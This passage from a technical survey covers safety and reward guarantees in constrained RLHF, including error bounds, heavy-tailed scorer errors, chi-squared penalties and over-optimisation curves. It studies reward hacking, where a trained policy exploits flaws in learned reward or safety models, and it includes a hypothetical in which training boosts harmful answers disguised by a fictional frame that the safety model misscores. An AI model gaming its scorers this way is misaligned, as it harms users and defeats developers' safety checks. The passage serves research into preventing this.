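A safety model with a reliability of 0.8 and a true variance of 1 has an ε_g of about 0.71. If a developer sets b = 2 and wants a guaranteed true gain of at least 1, the theorem requires ε_g to fall to 0.38 at 1 nat, which takes about 3.5 times as many comparisons, assuming the error falls at the rate given above. At 5 nats, ε_g must fall to 0.0095, which takes about 5,600 times as many comparisons, and the tighter version of the theorem barely helps.

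KL divergence alone does not determine D₂. With best-of-N sampling and no tied scores, E_ref[w²] is N²/(2N − 1), and no response becomes more than N times as likely. Best-of-403 has a KL divergence of 5 nats, yet its multiple is only 11. The normal distribution gives a much larger value because a few responses become thousands of times more likely, and squaring the weights makes them dominate the average.

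Huang and colleagues note that D₂ is finite whenever the scores are bounded. If the combined score varies by at most R on any prompt, w is at most e^(R/β), and the theorem's multiple is at most (1 + e^(R/(2β)))/√2. For R = 10 and β = 0.1, this last bound exceeds 10²¹. So the short form is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a small shortfall when ε_g is small.

The same weights limit the accuracy of the method's first stage, which estimates the tilted policy's safety from reference responses. As a rule of thumb, n weighted samples are worth n/E_ref[w²] unweighted ones. Huang and colleagues used 128 responses per prompt, which are worth about 17 at 1 nat and two at 2 nats if ln w is normal. Samples this small miss the safest responses, which are more likely under the tilted policy, so the estimate understates the gain available at each λ. This fits the earlier finding that λ comes out too high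 when there are few responses and the margin is large.

### The extra assumption behind the helpfulness guarantee

The theorem also covers the objective, which is the average true reward minus the KL penalty. Let π* be the optimal policy for the true scorers. The objective of π̂ falls short of that of π* by at most

(√(1/2 + D₂(π̂)) + √(1/2 + D₂(π*))) · ε_r.

Only the reward model's error appears in this bound, even though the safety model also helps to choose the policy, because the bound additionally assumes that π* meets the constraint according to the learned safety model. The proof needs this assumption because π̂ is the best only among policies that the learned constraint allows. If that constraint excludes π*, nothing guarantees that π̂ is nearly as good.

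π* can easily violate the learned constraint. When the true constraint binds, π* has a true gain of exactly b, so its learned gain falls below b if the safety model's average error is even slightly lower under π* than under the reference policy.

In this version of the two-response example, the reward model is exact but the safety model underrates the cautious response by 0.5. The true optimum picks the cautious response 75% of the time and has a safety gain of 0.50, but its gain under the safety model is only 0.375. To reach 0.50 on the learned score, training has to raise the probability of the cautious response to 83%. The true safety gain is then 0.67, which is more than the developer asked for. The objective drops from 0.12 to −0.08, although the formula would allow no loss because ε_r = 0.

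The safety guarantee doesn't need this assumption. It requires only that some policy exceeds the margin according to the learned safety model and that training finds the optimal one. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) object that the assumption is hard to verify. To verify it, a developer would have to know π*, which depends on the true scores.

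### A typical case with normally distributed scores

The theorem covers the worst case, in which the safety model most overestimates the safety of the responses that gain the most probability during training. Random errors do less harm. The hypothetical example below, which is not from these papers, shows the effect of errors unrelated to helpfulness or true safety.

Suppose that, among the reference policy's responses to each prompt, the reward r, the true safety score g and the safety model's error e are jointly normal. The variance of g is 1, and e is independent of r and g. The safety model's reliability is ρ, so the learned score ĝ = g + e has variance 1/ρ. Helpfulness and safety conflict, so r and g have covariance −κ, where κ > 0.

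For normal distributions, the tilted policy has a simple form. Variances stay the same, and the mean of any quantity moves by its covariance with r + λĝ, divided by β. The reward therefore lowers average safety by κ/β. To end with a learned gain of b, the safety term has to make up for this loss and add b, so it must raise the learned score by b + κ/β. Only a share ρ of that rise is true safety, and the rest comes from selecting responses that the model overrates. Therefore,

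true gain = ρ(b + κ/β) − κ/β = ρb − (1 − ρ)κ/β.

The table uses b = 2 and κ = 1. Its last column gives the theorem's lower bound for ρ = 0.8. This bound also depends on the variance of r, which is set to 2.

| β | Gain according to the safety model | True gain, ρ = 0.8 | True gain, ρ = 0.5 | Theorem's lower bound, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | −26 |
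| 0.25 | 2 | 0.8 | −1 | −37,000 |

With a reliability of 0.5 and β = 0.25, training leaves the policy less safe than the reference policy, even though its learned safety score exactly meets the margin. The reward lowers true safety by 4. The safety term raises the learned score by 6 but true safety by only 3.

A weaker KL penalty makes the result worse, even with the same safety model and margin. Optimizing the reward then reduces safety more, and the policy depends more on the safety model to offset this. True safety falls below the reference level when ρ is less than κ/(κ + bβ), which is one third at β = 1 and two thirds at β = 0.25. On the most pessimistic reading of its accuracy, the first Safe RLHF cost model had a reliability of about 0.48, which is between these two thresholds. But the values of κ and b are invented, so this comparison doesn't show that the model trained with it became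 less safe.

The theorem's bound is far below the true gain in every row. At β = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, the policy is 11 nats from the reference, and the bound is useless even though the policy keeps 40% of the required gain. A huge error bound therefore means only that the safety model's average error on reference responses isn't enough to tell whether the policy is safe.

The calculation also assumes that the safety model's errors are uncorrelated with the reward. If their covariance with the training reward is q, the true gain falls by a further ρq/β. A positive q means the safety model tends to overrate responses that score well on helpfulness, which might happen if both models favour long or confident answers. Raising the reward then also raises the learned safety score, so λ settles at a lower value and the policy gets less real pressure towards safety.

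Even a weak correlation can greatly change the true safety gain when β is small. With ρ = 0.8, β = 0.25 and q = 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.28), the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.16. A negative q raises the gain. Reward-model errors unrelated to both true and learned safety make the policy less helpful but do not change the true safety gain in this example.

Using normal distributions simplifies the arithmetic, but it also means assuming that the safety model is as reliable on responses that were very rare before training as it is on ordinary reference responses. This is a strong assumption at 11 nats.

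### Optimisation error

So far, π̂ has been the exact optimum for the learned scorers. Real training may stop short of it, which adds *optimisation error* to the scorer error. If the learned gain falls short of b by some amount u, the tighter version of the bound becomes

true gain ≥ b − u − √D₂ · ε_g.

By scoring new responses from the trained policy with the safety model, a developer can estimate u but not the last term.

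Alternating updates of the policy and λ tend to overshoot, which can produce a large u. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates this with a simple problem in which one player raises a score and the other lowers it. If the score is the product xy, x rises by a step proportional to y while y falls by a step proportional to x. The solution is x = y = 0, but the two values circle around it. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies their distance from the solution by about 1.005, so after 500 updates they are 12 times as far away. An average over all the updates can still converge, but developers normally deploy the last policy.

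The paper's remedy is to anticipate the next update. Its practical version updates λ using twice the current constraint gradient minus the previous one. If the policy was 0.5 short of the requirement and is now 0.3 short, the update treats the shortfall as 0.1, so λ changes more slowly before it overshoots. In a small test with two responses and β = 0.05, where the reference policy was already optimal, ordinary updates kept oscillating, while updates using this method settled.

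The paper proves that, with suitable step sizes, the distance from the latest policy and multiplier to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that the reference policy gives every possible response some minimum probability, and that at least one policy exceeds the safety requirement. It also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. For a neural network, the paper guarantees only that training approaches a region around the optimum, whose size depends on sampling noise and approximation error.

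A small distance means a small u. If safety scores lie between −1 and 1 and the policy is within 0.02 nats of the optimum, its average learned score is within 0.2 of the optimum's, by Pinsker's inequality. But the optimum in this theorem is for the learned scorers. In the last row of the Gaussian example with ρ = 0.5, a perfect optimiser would converge to a policy with a true gain of −1. The paper's experiments don't address this problem either, because they evaluate the policies with the same reward and cost models used in training.

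Several related guarantees also concern optimisation. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to turn questions into database queries, bounds the gap between the constrained problem and its dual. The gap depends mainly on how well the network can represent the policies the theory allows, and it disappears if the network can represent them all. The same limitation applies to the one-shot method, since a real network may not match the tilted policy exactly.

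*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a bound on the constraint violation from a bound on combined error. If the loss in reward plus C times the violation is at most δ, and C is at least 2λ*, then the violation is at most 2δ/C. This holds because each unit of violation can raise the reward by at most λ*, which offsets at most half of the penalty C. With λ* = 1, C = 2 and δ = 0.1, the policy violates the constraint by at most 0.1. The paper also bounds the bias in its estimate of the constraint. Part of that bias falls roughly in proportion to √(log M/M) as the number of samples M grows, so 100 times as many samples reduce that part by a factor of seven to ten.

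*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds its limit. The paper proves a bound on how far the trained policy's average cost can still exceed that limit. This cost is the score from a learned cost model, so whether the bound also certifies safety depends on the model's errors on the trained policy's responses.

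### Guarantees in terms of preference data

Du and colleagues bound the true cost directly, without assuming a known error for the learned scorers. Their bound depends on which responses the preference data cover.

The algorithm first trains a policy on helpfulness comparisons with DPO. It then trains a second policy on harmfulness comparisons, using the first policy for information about helpfulness. After each round, people judge whether samples from the new policy are safe, and the algorithm raises or lowers λ accordingly. Because people judge the policy's own samples, they would notice if a cost model overrated its safety and kept λ too low.

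After K rounds, the algorithm picks one of the K policies at random. With high probability, its true average cost exceeds the limit by at most a sum of three kinds of error:

- optimisation error, which falls in proportion to 1/√K;
- error in the safety estimates, which falls as people judge more responses and as more people judge each one;
- error from the preference data, which depends on how well the comparisons cover responses from the optimal policy and from the policies produced in training.

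The last term plays a similar role to D₂ in Huang and colleagues' theorem. It is largest for responses that appear in no comparison and smaller for those that appear often. If training moves the policy towards responses missing from the data, adding more comparisons like the existing ones does little to tighten the bound. Poor helpfulness data also loosen the safety bound here, whereas Huang and colleagues' bound on the safety gain contains only the safety model's error.

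The data term also grows exponentially with the range of the scores. Its multiplier contains e^C + e^(−C) + 2, where C is the largest possible cost. This sum is about 150 for C = 5 and 22,000 for C = 10. The growth occurs because, under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick the safer of two responses with probability 0.993 when their costs differ by 5 and 0.998 when they differ by 6. Distinguishing these cases takes a great many comparisons, but the average cost depends on which is right.

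The safety judgments have the same weakness. The algorithm converts the share of people who call a response unsafe into a cost, using the inverse of the logistic function. If nobody calls it unsafe, the estimated cost is minus infinity. For a response with a true cost of −5, this would happen about half the time even with 100 judges, so the guarantee needs very many judgments per response.

Du and colleagues also analyse a version that collects new comparisons during training and encourages the policy to try responses that the data cover poorly. Its guarantee no longer depends on the coverage of the original dataset, but the number of rounds has to be large relative to the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses. The analysis assumes that nothing learned about one response carries over to another, so every possible response counts separately, and a vocabulary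 of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens. New data can therefore remove the dependence on coverage in principle, but the bound gives no usable number for a language model.

The versions that Du and colleagues tested also differ from the one they analysed. Because human feedback during training is expensive, one version keeps λ fixed at a value between 1 and 4. The other adjusts λ using a cost model from the Safe RLHF project instead of human judgments, so errors in the cost model could again keep λ too low.

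## Theoretical cases where a small average error causes a large loss

Once a policy is a few nats from the reference policy, Huang and colleagues' bound is so loose that it rules out almost nothing, but a loose bound doesn't prove that training goes wrong. Several papers therefore construct cases in which a scorer has a tiny average error on its training data but a policy trained on its scores still does badly. This can happen because average error weights each response by how often it appears in the data, while training makes the highest-scoring responses more common, even if they were rare in the data and scored wrongly.

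### Rare responses with large errors

*Regret* is the difference in average true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that low training error does not guarantee low regret. For a fixed data distribution, a small enough error keeps regret low. But for any error above zero, some data distributions allow high regret, even with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

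In a made-up example, the reference policy splits almost all its probability equally between a good response with a true reward of 1 and a poor one with a true reward of 0. Once in 10,000 times, it writes a flawed response whose true reward is also 0 but whose score is 2. The reward model scores the other two responses exactly, so its mean squared error over the reference policy's responses is only 0.0004. A policy that maximises the score alone always gives the flawed response. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives it 3% of the time at β = 0.2 and 81% of the time at β = 0.1.

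The flawed response becomes more likely than the good one when the KL weight β falls below about 0.12. If the flawed response were 100 times rarer, the mean squared error would also be 100 times smaller, but the threshold would fall only to 0.08. This is because the error shrinks in proportion to the response's probability, while the threshold depends on the logarithm of that probability.

The guarantee for very small errors holds because the squared error on any response is at most the mean squared error divided by that response's probability. If every response had a probability of at least one in 10,000, a mean squared error of 0.000001 would limit each error to 0.1. Language models give most possible responses far smaller probabilities, so the guarantee offers little practical protection.

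### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when errors can be arbitrarily large. They write the learned score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

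If scores U are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. To prove this, Kwa and colleagues pick a large threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t, which adds about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. They also prove that if true quality V is light-tailed, any gain in average true quality over the reference policy goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

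The table compares two made-up scorers with the same error variance, 0.75. True quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and is independent of the error. The light-tailed error is also normally distributed, while the heavy-tailed error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. All the policies are 0.1 nats from the reference policy.

| Error | Policy | Gain in learned score | True gain |
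|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | Optimal for the learned score | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Heavy-tailed | Favours responses with errors above 100 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Heavy-tailed | Favours responses with errors above 10,000 | 70 | 0 |
| Heavy-tailed | Favours responses with errors above 1,000,000 | 4,300 | 0 |

Responses that the reference policy writes once in 10¹⁸ attempts make up 0.3% of the last policy's output. Neither mean squared error nor the KL divergence of the trained policies distinguishes the two scorers.

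Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true quality rises without limit as β falls. Independence matters because the factor exp((V + X)/β) then splits into one part for quality and one for error, so the policy favours high quality just as it would if there were no error.

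Assuming only that the error averages zero at every level of quality does not guarantee that selecting for higher scores will keep improving quality. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality, V, is normal with a variance of 1. The error is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If a developer keeps only responses with very high scores, nearly all of them are mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because responses near the top of the noisy range need slightly less error to pass, but either way quality stops improving.

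These theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training will produce them. With an unbounded heavy-tailed score, the penalised objective has no maximum, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think failure is likely when developers hold KL divergence at a fixed value, because making rare errors more extreme raises the score more, for the same KL divergence, than improving ordinary responses does.

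Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, although its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The best token sequence they found in a search for high scores got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models are now old. Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but don't prove it.

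Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in practice, and heavy tails can't fully explain it if their reward models were light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality depend on each other, for example because the features that a reward model wrongly rewards also make responses worse. A bounded score would rule out the unlimited gains in the table but not high regret, as the flawed response with a score of 2 shows.

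### The information needed to specify a safe objective

More preference data should reduce these errors, but the amount needed may be impractical for a capable agent that developers judge by the results of its actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a lower bound on that amount in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, the designer specifies a proxy reward for outcomes before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward.

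They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the average true reward from acting with no knowledge of the environment, which is usually useless but harmless. The other is the average from skilfully pursuing an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be much worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least

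(1/p) · KL(Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(v))

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number v is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the true reward it yields, and Bern(v) is a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability v.

Marklund and colleagues explain the factor 1/p with a case in which outcomes are divided at random into L = 1/p groups and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which one, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups. This multiplies the information needed for one safe choice by L.

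With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. One comparison provides at most one bit, so reaching the bound with comparisons alone would take at least 4 million of them. The smaller BeaverTails release has about 30,000 for each ranking. But reward models start from language models, which have learned a great deal about human preferences from text. That information counts towards the total, and nobody has measured how much there is.

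The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is harmful reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting true reward be constant within known groups of outcomes, and p then refers to whole groups. They argue that the bound stays large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

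This is less convincing for chat models. A refusal is safe on almost every prompt, and the policy can always produce one, so p for the group of refusals is close to 1 and the bound drops to a few bits. The theorem also concerns objectives that score outcomes, whereas a safety model that reads a response mostly scores the action. The result is more relevant to agents, such as the paper's example of a system that maintains software for a power grid. If the agent is rewarded for reducing outages, it can loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages until there is a serious failure.

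Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting optimisation can avoid this loss. For any amount of information, however small, some proxy and some strength of KL penalty produce a policy that beats the harmless baseline, provided that the best uninformed policies differ in true value. The proof doesn't show which strength to use. The researchers also suggest updating the reward during deployment, which their model doesn't cover because it fixes the reward in advance.

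### Pessimistic estimates

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse reward models whose score is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the maximum-likelihood weights become accurate on average over the compared pairs as data grow, but they also give an example in which a policy that maximises the resulting score keeps failing even with more data.

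The example has four responses and two relevant features. The first feature lowers the true reward by 1, and the second raises it by 0.1. Suppose the data contain 9,999 comparisons of A with B and one comparison of B with C.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Learned score after one misleading choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 | 1.36 |
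| C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller picks B over C with probability 0.27. When that happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature the highest weight the model allows, and the policy chooses A, losing 1.0 compared with D. The mean squared error on the compared pairs is only about 0.001, because all but one of them compare A with B. More comparisons of A with B don't help, since both have the first feature. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however large the dataset gets.

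Their *pessimistic* method keeps every set of weights reasonably consistent with the data and scores each policy by its lowest average reward under any of them. One comparison provides very little information about the first feature, so A and B could be very bad and the method avoids them. D's reward depends only on the second feature, which thousands of comparisons have measured. The method can therefore choose D even though D appears in no comparison, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

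The general guarantee requires data that cover the features of a good policy, but not those of every bad response. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of scores, as in Du and colleagues' bound. The method also depends on having the right features, but a neural network learns its features during training, and nobody can compute its full set of plausible weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy can substitute for pessimism. Disagreement within an ensemble is another substitute.

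### Correlated proxies and the χ² penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ask which penalty would guarantee an improvement. They call a score a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation, c, with true reward under the reference policy. This definition does not limit how wrong the proxy can be on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

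Their main theorem measures gains in standard deviations under the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)).

The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, where w is again the factor by which training changes a response's probability. It is twice the D₂ in Huang and colleagues' bound. The theorem holds because the standardised proxy is the sum of c times the standardised true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a variance of 1 − c², so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, training can raise its average by at most √((1 − c²) · χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from true reward.

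With c = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 1, the lower bound on the true gain is 0.63 at χ² = 1 and −0.42 at χ² = 10. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with one that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy. The multiple is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − c²), so a less accurate proxy gets a stronger penalty. Calculating it requires an estimate of c, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will have a bound above zero.

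The KL and χ² penalties differ most on rare responses. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%, it adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence but 100 to the χ² divergence. The χ² penalty also closes the gap that Kwa and colleagues found, as long as the error has a finite variance. In the earlier made-up comparison, the light-tailed policy has a χ² divergence of 0.22. If the χ² divergence is limited to that value, the heavy-tailed error can raise the average score by at most 0.41, however extreme its largest values are.

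In experiments with chat models, the χ² penalty has only a small advantage over the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models on a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold standard. The reference policy had a gold score of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

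The differences were larger in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but led to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. What worked was penalising differences in how often the two policies reached each combination of state and action. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single chat response, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds a newer method on the same definition.

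### Rare unsafe responses under a safety constraint

Laidlaw and colleagues remark that adding constraints only moves the problem from specifying a reward to specifying the constraints. A hypothetical example shows how this applies to a learned safety model. On a dangerous prompt, the reference policy refuses half the time and otherwise gives a harmful answer. Refusals have a reward of 0 and a safety score of +1, while harmful answers have a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. Once in 10,000 times, the harmful answer is disguised, for example by a fictional frame, and the safety model wrongly scores it +1. All other scores are exact.

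The safety model is right about 99.99% of responses, and its ε_g is 0.03. A test on 3,000 responses, roughly the number held out in BeaverTails, would have a 74% chance of containing no disguised answers. The developer sets a safety margin of b = 0.8.

| β | Disguised harmful answers after training | Safety gain according to the safety model | True safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.8 | 0.80 |
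| 0.2 | 2.6% | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.8 | −0.67 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.8 | −1.00 |

The constraint reduces openly harmful answers to 10% in every row. But the multiplier λ raises the probabilities of refusals and disguised answers by the same factor, because their safety scores are equal. Only the reward model then distinguishes between them, and it correctly scores the disguised answer higher because that answer is more helpful to the person asking. The failure therefore requires neither an error in the reward model nor heavy tails.

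Heavy-tailed safety scores would create a different problem, because one response with a learned cost of −100 can offset 100 responses with a cost of +1. Developers can prevent this by capping how safe any response can appear, for example by treating every cost below −5 as −5. Capping how unsafe a response can appear is riskier, because training would then penalize a catastrophic answer no more than a moderately harmful one. Neither cap affects the disguised answers, because their scores are within the normal range.

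A χ² limit restricts disguised answers much more than a KL limit does. Among policies that meet the margin in this example, a limit of 1 nat on KL divergence allows up to 11% disguised answers, while a limit of 1 on χ² divergence allows 0.6%. If disguised answers were 100 times rarer, the KL limit would still allow 7%, but the χ² limit would allow only 0.06%. However, the χ² limit restricts excellent safe answers just as strictly if the reference policy rarely writes them.

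A pessimistic safety score would help if disguised answers were unfamiliar to the safety model. Their lowest plausible score would then fall below that of a refusal, and λ could separate the two. But if the model relies on features that disguised answers share with many safe responses, such as a fictional setting, it would wrongly score them as safe with high confidence. People would then have to label new responses from the trained policy. At β = 0.1, about 83% of the policy's answers to such prompts are harmful, so a small sample would expose the failure if the labellers recognise the harm. At β = 0.2, disguised answers make up 2.6% of responses, and a sample of 50 would contain none about a quarter of the time.

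## Simulations of over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judgment

The constructed cases prove that a tiny average error can ruin a policy, but they don't show how soon this happens with real language models. Researchers measure this in simulations where a large reward model, called the gold model, stands in for people.

### The gold-model design

The gold model labels pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learn from those labels. Researchers then optimise a policy against one of the proxies, and the gold model scores the policy's responses at each stage. Because the gold model also supplied the training labels, any gap between its scores and the proxy's comes from what the proxy failed to learn.

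Gao and colleagues ran the best-known of these simulations in 2022, with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them for testing. It always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers set the initial policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

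One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Answers were ranked by the score from a 12-million-parameter proxy. The top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado, and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on gold. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the curves become smooth only when averaged over many questions.

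### Curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues expressed the average gold gain, R, as a function of d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy:

- best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − γd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ ln d)

The coefficients α and γ come from fitting the curves to the data. (The original paper writes β instead of γ, but that β is unrelated to the KL weight.) A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger γ makes it start falling sooner.

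Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold for very small values of d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2γ), where the gain is α²/(4γ). The paper plots the coefficients without listing their values, so this example uses illustrative values of α = 1 and γ = 0.2. The gain then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or N ≈ 1,400. At N = 60,000, the gain is 1.16. Sampling about 43 times as many responses therefore reduces the gain by 7%, while the proxy score keeps rising. If γ were half as large, the maximum gain would double to 2.5 and the peak would move to 25 nats.

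γ decreased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size. The peak is at d = e^(α/γ − 1), so it is very sensitive to γ. With α = 1, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7 nats to 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.4 to 1.8.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

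Independent, normally distributed errors would only shrink the gold gain in proportion to the proxy's reliability, so they would not produce a peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps.

### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

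With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, but one pass through 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

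They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tests ensembles in the same design, reports exceptions among proxies with 44 million parameters each. The one with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did.

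*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reproduced the basic pattern in a small experiment with other models. Its proxies were built on Pythia-1B and trained on 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons, and its gold standard was a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on all 9,600. The proxies' rankings correlated weakly with the gold model's, at 0.19 to 0.36 on average. The gold score still improved at first as N grew, then fell.

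Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger one to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, partly because it was better to begin with. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement-learning experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy settled closer to the initial policy. At any given divergence, its proxy score was higher than without the penalty, but its gold score was no better. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

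The finding is compatible with the later experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which the best KL penalty gave a much better policy than no penalty. They compared policies from the end of training, and stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have closed much of the gap.

Training new reward models on fresh labels is another way to delay the peak. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one, the gold gain rises by γd ln k, according to the reinforcement-learning formula. For three rounds, the number that Dai and colleagues used, the increase is about 1.1γd. This calculation assumes that α and γ stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round sum to d. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

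### The same pattern in direct preference optimisation

DPO does not train a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found similar curves in 2024. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried DPO and two methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven KL weights. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 posts with summaries from the dataset, and used the win rate in place of the gold score.

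Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. With a small KL weight, many runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models over-optimised soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, which has the shape of their best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore confirm that performance peaks, but they aren't enough to determine the exact form of the curve. Among models of the same size, a policy's accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict its win rate.

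The paper traces the problem to the comparisons, which constrain only the relative probabilities of the responses they include. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses to a prompt equally often, and labellers preferred each of them once. The DPO loss is lowest when the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy can do this by writing each half the time, or by writing each 1% of the time and using the other 98% for a third response that was never compared with any other.

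Unlike the gold-model design, this experiment used different judges for training and evaluation, with people choosing the preferred summaries and GPT-4 judging the results. Part of the fall in win rates could therefore reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers.

### How the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula for how the gain depends on the amount of data. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

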